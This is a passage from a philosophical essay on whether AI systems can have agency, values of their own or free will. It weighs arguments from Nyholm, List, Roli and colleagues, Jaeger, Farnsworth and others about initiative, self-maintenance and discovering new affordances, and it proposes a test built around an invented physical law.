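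In *Autonomy*, Wheeler discusses the philosopher Margaret Boden's way of describing such differences. On her view, an agent is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, the more it has generated those mechanisms itself, and the more it can reflect on and change them. Wheeler thinks that full autonomy also requires an agent to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience. A language model learns a great deal in training, but in ordinary use its parameters usually stay the same from one conversation to the next. It can save notes about what happened, but that is different from coming to value something new.

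### Acting only when someone asks

List discusses a different objection from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argued in 2018 that we should see AI systems as collaborating with people rather than acting on their own. In this collaboration, people "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the machines do. A self-driving car, for example, goes nowhere until someone gives it a destination.

List replies that an agent doesn't have to be active all the time. A hibernating animal's agency is inactive for months, and a language model's may be inactive between prompts. Some systems could also go on choosing for a long time after a single instruction. A military drone, for example, could watch a coastline and respond to threats nobody listed in advance. He thinks the capacity to take initiative comes in degrees.

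This reply works well against the complaint that people have to start the system. A doctor on call may do nothing until the phone rings, but she still decides how to treat the patient. The reply is less effective against Nyholm's point about supervision. If a person approves every step, she may be the one making the choices, even if the system suggests them. That point applies much less to a drone that goes for weeks without supervision than to a chatbot whose user corrects each paragraph.

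Taking initiative doesn't give a system values of its own either. The drone could spend years inventing new ways to protect the coast without caring what happens to it. The comparison with hibernation leaves out whether the same commitments are there after each gap between prompts, which matters more than the gap itself. An animal wakes up with the same needs it had in the autumn, and a person still cares about her family while she is asleep. A model's general dispositions also persist between prompts, because they depend on its parameters. But if its more specific preferences depend on whether the next prompt asks for a school essay or a video script, they don't persist in the way that cares do.

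### Which accounts the objection affects

The objection that an AI system doesn't care about anything does not affect McCarthy's account. In his example, Greedy John needs only to prefer one outcome to another. It doesn't matter whether he cares about money or where his preference came from. Empowerment doesn't require values, because it measures only how much an agent's actions affect what it later senses.

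Unlike McCarthy, List requires a system to have beliefs and goals that explain what it does. But he doesn't require the goals to be cares, and he explicitly rejects the demand that an agent control everything that shaped its preferences. Evidence that a model's preferences shift with the task could still count against it on his view, since it would fail his first condition if its goals changed so much between tasks that they no longer helped explain its behaviour. If the model pursued one goal steadily throughout one task and a different goal throughout the next, though, he could still say that it chose freely during each.

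The objection is serious only for the latitude account. Its claim that AI systems care about nothing goes beyond the evidence, but researchers have not shown that any current system has a wide range of lasting, intrinsic commitments that guide its actions across different tasks. Without such evidence, the number and variety of a system's plans are no reason to rank it high in latitude. This would change if researchers found such commitments, even if developers had put them there.

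## The objection that only living things find new options

Some critics would say that even if developers gave an AI system lasting commitments, it couldn't find new ways to act on them. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that a program can only work through possibilities already built into it, whereas an organism can discover possibilities that nobody has thought of. If they are right, AI systems lack the power that Sripada thinks makes humans freer than other animals. But they draw the line in a different place from Sripada, because they think even bacteria have a little of this power.

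### The uses of a screwdriver

The argument is about affordances, such as the uses of a tool. It has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
2. Knowing one use of an object does not, in general, allow anyone to deduce another.
3. Organisms nevertheless discover new uses.
4. An algorithm works with a predefined set of categories, properties and rules (its *ontology*), and can only deduce or recombine what that set contains.
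5. Therefore, an algorithm cannot discover a use that its ontology doesn't already cover.
6. Therefore, organisms can do something that no algorithm can.

People use screwdrivers to turn screws, but also to open paint cans, wedge doors open and scrape putty off windows. Roli and colleagues call the uses of such an object indefinite. There may be a limited number of them, but nobody could list them all, because the uses depend on what people want and what else they have to hand.

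Suppose a planning program has to open a can of paint, and all it has stored about screwdrivers is that they turn screws. It will fail, because nothing about lids follows from that. If a programmer adds that a screwdriver is thin and stiff, and that anything thin and stiff can lever up a lid, the program will find the solution. But it will fail again when someone needs a weight for a plumb line or a piece of metal to complete a circuit, until the programmer adds facts about weight and conductivity. Each addition covers only the kinds of use the programmer has thought of.

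Roli and colleagues compare such a program to a world of Lego bricks. The bricks fit together in a vast number of ways, all determined by their shapes. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can join bricks that don't fit and cut bricks into new shapes, so nobody can say in advance what counts as a piece. People improvise this way when they plug a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some tape.

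The first two premises are plausible. The third is clearly true of people but less clearly true of other organisms. Roli and colleagues say that even bacteria must have a limited ability to exploit new opportunities, since more complex behaviour evolved from theirs. But a population of bacteria can start living on a new food because a few mutants happen to survive on it, without any bacterium discovering anything. Such bacteria would be Darwinian creatures in Dennett's sense. Roli and colleagues also credit New Caledonian crows with sophisticated improvisation, yet in Taylor and colleagues' 2014 experiment the crows failed to find a new action that two-year-old children found.

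### Deciding what to consider

Before the student can compare holiday plans, she has to settle what to take into account, and a related argument concerns this step. The price of canvas may matter, while the number of tiles in the dormitory bathroom almost certainly doesn't. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) call the ability to pick out what matters *relevance realization* and argue that no algorithm can fully capture it.

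The objection uses a distinction that the statistician Leonard Savage drew in 1954. In a *small world*, such as a game of chess, every problem is well defined. Organisms live in a *large world*, where most problems are vague and clues are scarce, ambiguous or misleading. An organism has to turn a vague problem into a definite one before solving it.

An algorithm could search for the relevant facts, but it would first need a set of facts to search. Choosing that set is another search problem, which needs its own set, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't stop this regress, because an agent has to notice the relevant features of a situation to know which rule applies. A general definition of relevance wouldn't help either, because the things that are relevant in different situations have no property in common.

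Jaeger and colleagues think organisms escape the regress because their goals, actions and affordances keep changing one another. The student might visit the studio to buy canvas, discover that the large room is free, and decide to attempt a bigger painting. Nobody could give her a fixed list of relevant facts at the start, because what is relevant changes as she acts.

The regress shows that no agent can settle what is relevant by search alone. But organisms start from dispositions they didn't choose. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from toxins because its ancestors survived by doing so. A network could similarly start from dispositions acquired in training, which would make some considerations stand out without any search. Jaeger and colleagues would reply that people chose the training objective, so the network picks out what is relevant to their goals rather than its own. That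 may be so, but where the goals came from doesn't show that the network can't work out what is relevant to them.

### Acting to stay alive

According to these critics, an organism has goals of its own because it must act to go on existing. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) bases this claim on *autopoiesis*, the ability of a living thing to manufacture itself. A cell makes proteins, fats and other large molecules, which fold and fit together correctly only under the right internal conditions. The cell maintains those conditions by using proteins and fats it has made to control what passes through its membrane. Each process depends on the others, and the cell dies if they stop.

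The cell therefore needs food and has to avoid poison, and nobody had to give it these goals. Its options matter because swimming towards sugar, unlike swimming towards a toxin, helps it survive. A program has nothing similar at stake, since people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works. Jaeger concludes that artificial agents only mimic agency. Even a language model that learned from text without explicit instructions is completing text, a task that people set.

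Jaeger and colleagues likewise hold that only organisms are true agents, because only they act on their own behalf and for their own reasons. They cite the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, among others, for this position. They add that engineers can imitate motivation from outside, but that real motivation has to come from being fragile and mortal.

This explains a bacterium's goals much better than the student's, since painting does nothing to keep her alive. Jaeger treats suicide as a rare exception and says it takes considerable effort to overcome the survival instinct. But people often risk their lives for things they care about, as Sripada's ice climber does. People's goals may have evolutionary roots in the need to survive, but many no longer serve it. If a goal can be a person's own without helping her survive, it is unclear why a machine's goals would have to help it survive to be its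 own.

Self-maintenance also doesn't give an organism many options. Jaeger and colleagues describe the bacterium's responses as evolved habits with few alternatives and very little flexibility. The bacterium has a stake in what it does, but it may never represent two possible courses of action.

*The Embodied Hijack* gives self-maintenance a more modest role. It makes a living body's behaviour stable enough for people to explain reliably in terms of beliefs and desires. A machine whose behaviour was stable for some other reason might be explained that way too. *Interrogating artificial agency* replies more directly to the charge of mimicry, arguing that artificial agents can act even if their agency depends on human agency. That is a good answer to the claim that programs do nothing themselves, but it leaves open whether any of their goals are their own.

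### Rovers and Kantian wholes

Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, makes self-maintenance a condition of free will. The agent must also generate options from a self-model that can calculate the outcome of each possible response. This is close to McCarthy's criterion, but Farnsworth adds that the agent must choose using a goal it generated itself. For "deep" free will, it needs at least two levels of choice and goal. For instance, someone who wants to drink a whole bottle of whisky may think of the consequences and resist the desire. Farnsworth doesn't think free will requires consciousness.

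There must also be a self that does the choosing. Farnsworth thinks it has to be a *Kantian whole*, a system in which the existence of each part depends on the existence of the whole. He illustrates this with a model from chemistry, in which a set of reactions counts as such a whole if it meets two conditions. Some molecule in the system must catalyse (speed up) each reaction, and the reactions must be able to make all the system's molecules from raw materials in the environment. A very small example would be:

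```
Raw materials: a, b

Reaction 1:  a + b → c    (catalysed by d)
Reaction 2:  a + c → d    (catalysed by c)
```

The first reaction makes c, which the second needs, and the second makes d, which speeds up the first. The system takes in a and b but makes everything else itself.

People gathered the materials for a Mars rover, built it, programmed it and gave it its goal. Farnsworth says the rover and its human design team together seem to meet his condition, but the rover alone does not. He regards such robots as extensions of people, like very sophisticated hammers.

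The condition combines independence in maintaining one's body with independence in making decisions, and someone can have the second without the first. A woman whose kidneys have failed may depend on a dialysis machine that other people built and maintain, but she can still make up her own mind. Her self-determination seems to depend on whether anyone else controls her decisions. Farnsworth himself allows that building one's own body may not be essential to self-determination. If it isn't, a rover that set its own goals might qualify even though engineers built it.

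Farnsworth's conclusion is also narrower than Jaeger's. He says that living organisms are the only systems *known* to meet his conditions and that present-day robots fail mainly because they aren't Kantian wholes. Jaeger, by contrast, thinks it extremely unlikely that any program could be a true agent. He accepts that programs can emulate self-producing systems, including ones whose operations rewrite their own rules, but objects that a program doesn't make the chip it runs on, whereas a cell makes the enzymes that read its genes.

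Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, describes psychological agents as feedback control systems, which adjust their behaviour according to its results. This description doesn't require an agent to manufacture its own body. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he proposes that researchers who want more human-like AI study how agency evolved, including the shared agency that humans coordinate through language. Jaeger could say that a machine built this way would merely be a better mimic, but he would then need to explain what it still couldn't do.

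### Whether human brains have the same limit

An obvious reply is that people can't list all the uses of a screwdriver either. They have limited senses, memories and concepts, and Jaeger and colleagues say that no "limited being" could formalise a large world completely. People still find new uses, so being unable to list every use doesn't by itself prevent a system from finding new ones.

This reply exposes a gap in the argument. To find one more use for a screwdriver, an agent needs a way to come up with candidates and recognise one that works, not a complete list of uses. The first premise therefore gives no reason to think that an algorithm can't find new uses, so the argument depends on the fourth premise, that algorithms can't get beyond their ontology.

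Roli and colleagues compare their argument to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Roughly, Gödel showed that any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. But these rules still prove infinitely many theorems, including ones nobody has seen before. By analogy, any program would miss some uses of a screwdriver but might still find many that its programmer never considered. Roli and colleagues also accept that one can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it leaves out, though they say this process would never end.

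They could answer that people don't have a program's limits because living things are not algorithms. But the argument is supposed to prove that, so they need separate evidence for it. They cite the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued on mathematical grounds that no formal model can capture everything an organism might do. Even if he was right, a model might still be able to capture how an organism finds a new use for a screwdriver.

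Jaeger also warns that simulating a physical process doesn't show that the process is a computation. This is a fair point about brains, but it matters less for what machines can do. If a robot controlled by a simulated brain worked out how to open the paint can, it would have found the option whether or not real brains compute. Nobody has built such a simulation, so the comparison with brains shows a weakness in the argument but doesn't prove its conclusion false.

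Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a different argument, that nobody can perfectly model the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar criticism of it. He thinks they show only that such a model is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not logically impossible.

### New plans from a fixed set of movements

Another reply is that people have a fixed set of muscles, and everything they do with their bodies is a combination of muscle contractions, including opening a paint can with a screwdriver for the first time. A new plan can therefore be a recombination of movements they could already make. In the same way, a robot arm could open the can with a screwdriver even if nobody had ever listed that among its actions.

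This is a good answer to the claim that recombining fixed elements can't produce a new option, but it doesn't explain how the robot would find the right combination. Roli and colleagues raise this difficulty with their own example. A robot has to open coconuts, and its only tool is an engine block that it has been using as a paperweight. While moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it couldn't know that hardness and sharpness matter for opening coconuts and that pushing the block to the left doesn't. Roli and colleagues say that if the task requires several steps and none of them brings visible progress, the robot can succeed only by luck.

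Visible progress greatly shortens the search. Suppose the task takes three steps, and a random movement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right for each. If the robot can tell when it has completed a step and can continue from there, it will need about 3,000 movements on average. If it can detect success only after getting all three right in a row, it will need about a billion attempts.

But this makes discovery extremely slow, not impossible. And a robot doesn't have to search at random if it has learned from other tasks that hard edges break things. Roli and colleagues would say that the solution was then already in the robot's ontology. Yet they count it as discovering a new use when a person thinks of cracking a coconut on an engine block, and that person presumably relies on the same sort of knowledge.

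### AlphaZero's moves

AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, is a common counterexample to claims of this kind. Chai and Railton write that it is increasingly out of date to say that algorithms can produce only what someone has built or fed into them. AlphaZero developed its own way of evaluating positions, and the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov wrote that it had become the expert on the underlying structure of chess.

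AlphaZero shows that a program can do more than its designers know how to do. This doesn't contradict Roli and colleagues, who accept that chess programs surprise people. They argue that a surprising move still follows from the rules, and that it surprises people only because they can't calculate as far as the program can. Jaeger similarly describes chess and Go as well-defined tasks that happen to be hard for humans. On this view, a new move in chess is not like a new use for a screwdriver.

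AlphaZero's evaluations are a better counterexample than its moves. Its designers didn't tell it which features of a position to look for, so it may have formed categories they never supplied. Roli and colleagues argue that in such cases a learning system's categories are still implicit in its training, and that designers choose what it should maximise. The second point is true of AlphaZero, whose designers made winning its goal. Chai and Railton agree that people still set most AI systems' goals and leave the systems to form subgoals. But being given a goal doesn't prevent a system from finding a new way to reach it.

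Roli and colleagues also claim that a program's output depends entirely on its input, so none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the online discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replied that a language model's parameters are such a history, because the model acquired them in training. That seems right, since two models with different training can give different answers to the same prompt. But having this history doesn't satisfy the separate requirement that the system maintain itself.

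### Telling a new option from a recombined one

Much of the argument depends on what counts as "implicit" in a system's set-up. Avida is a computer simulation in which small programs compete and evolve. Some became parasites that fed on others, which could surprise even people who knew the simulation. Roli and colleagues say that this parasitism wasn't truly new, because the simulation allowed for such food sources from the start. By the same standard, using a screwdriver to open paint cans was implicit in the screwdriver's shape and the laws of physics before anyone tried it. If everything a program does counts as implicit in its set-up, no observation could count against the argument.

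Roli and colleagues take seriously the worry that observation may never distinguish true agency from a sophisticated imitation. They answer that their account explains more about living things than its rivals do. That is a reason to consider the account, but it doesn't test whether machines can find new options.

A fair test would first have to establish what the system already has. Researchers could build a simulated world with an invented law, for example that blue objects stick to wet surfaces, and check that nothing like it appears in the system's training data. They would give the system a task that it could complete only by using the law, such as hanging a blue tool on a wet wall to free its hands, without telling it about the law or rewarding partial progress. Then they would give it a different task that depends on the same law, such as sealing a leak with a blue block.

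A system that solved the first task by trying its familiar actions at random should need another random search to solve the second. A system that had discovered what blue objects can do should solve the second task much faster. Researchers could also look for a new internal representation of the stickiness. If suppressing it made the system fail both tasks but not unrelated ones, that would be strong evidence that the system had found a new option and was using it.

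Everyday objects are much less suitable for testing language models. A model that suggests cracking coconuts on an engine block may have learned the idea from Roli and colleagues' paper. Wenger and Kenett's tests of unusual uses for objects measured how much the answers varied, not whether those uses appeared in the models' training data. The 2026 robot trials come somewhat closer to a suitable test, because GPT-6 Astra struggled with unfamiliar objects. But its difficulty doesn't show that no algorithm could do better, and the researchers did not set out to distinguish new options from recombined ones.

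The crow experiment is a better model for such a test, because it tested whether an animal would do something it had never done or seen done. Researchers could adapt it for machines by replacing the crows' puzzle with the invented law. People should take the same test, since one premise of the argument is that they would pass.
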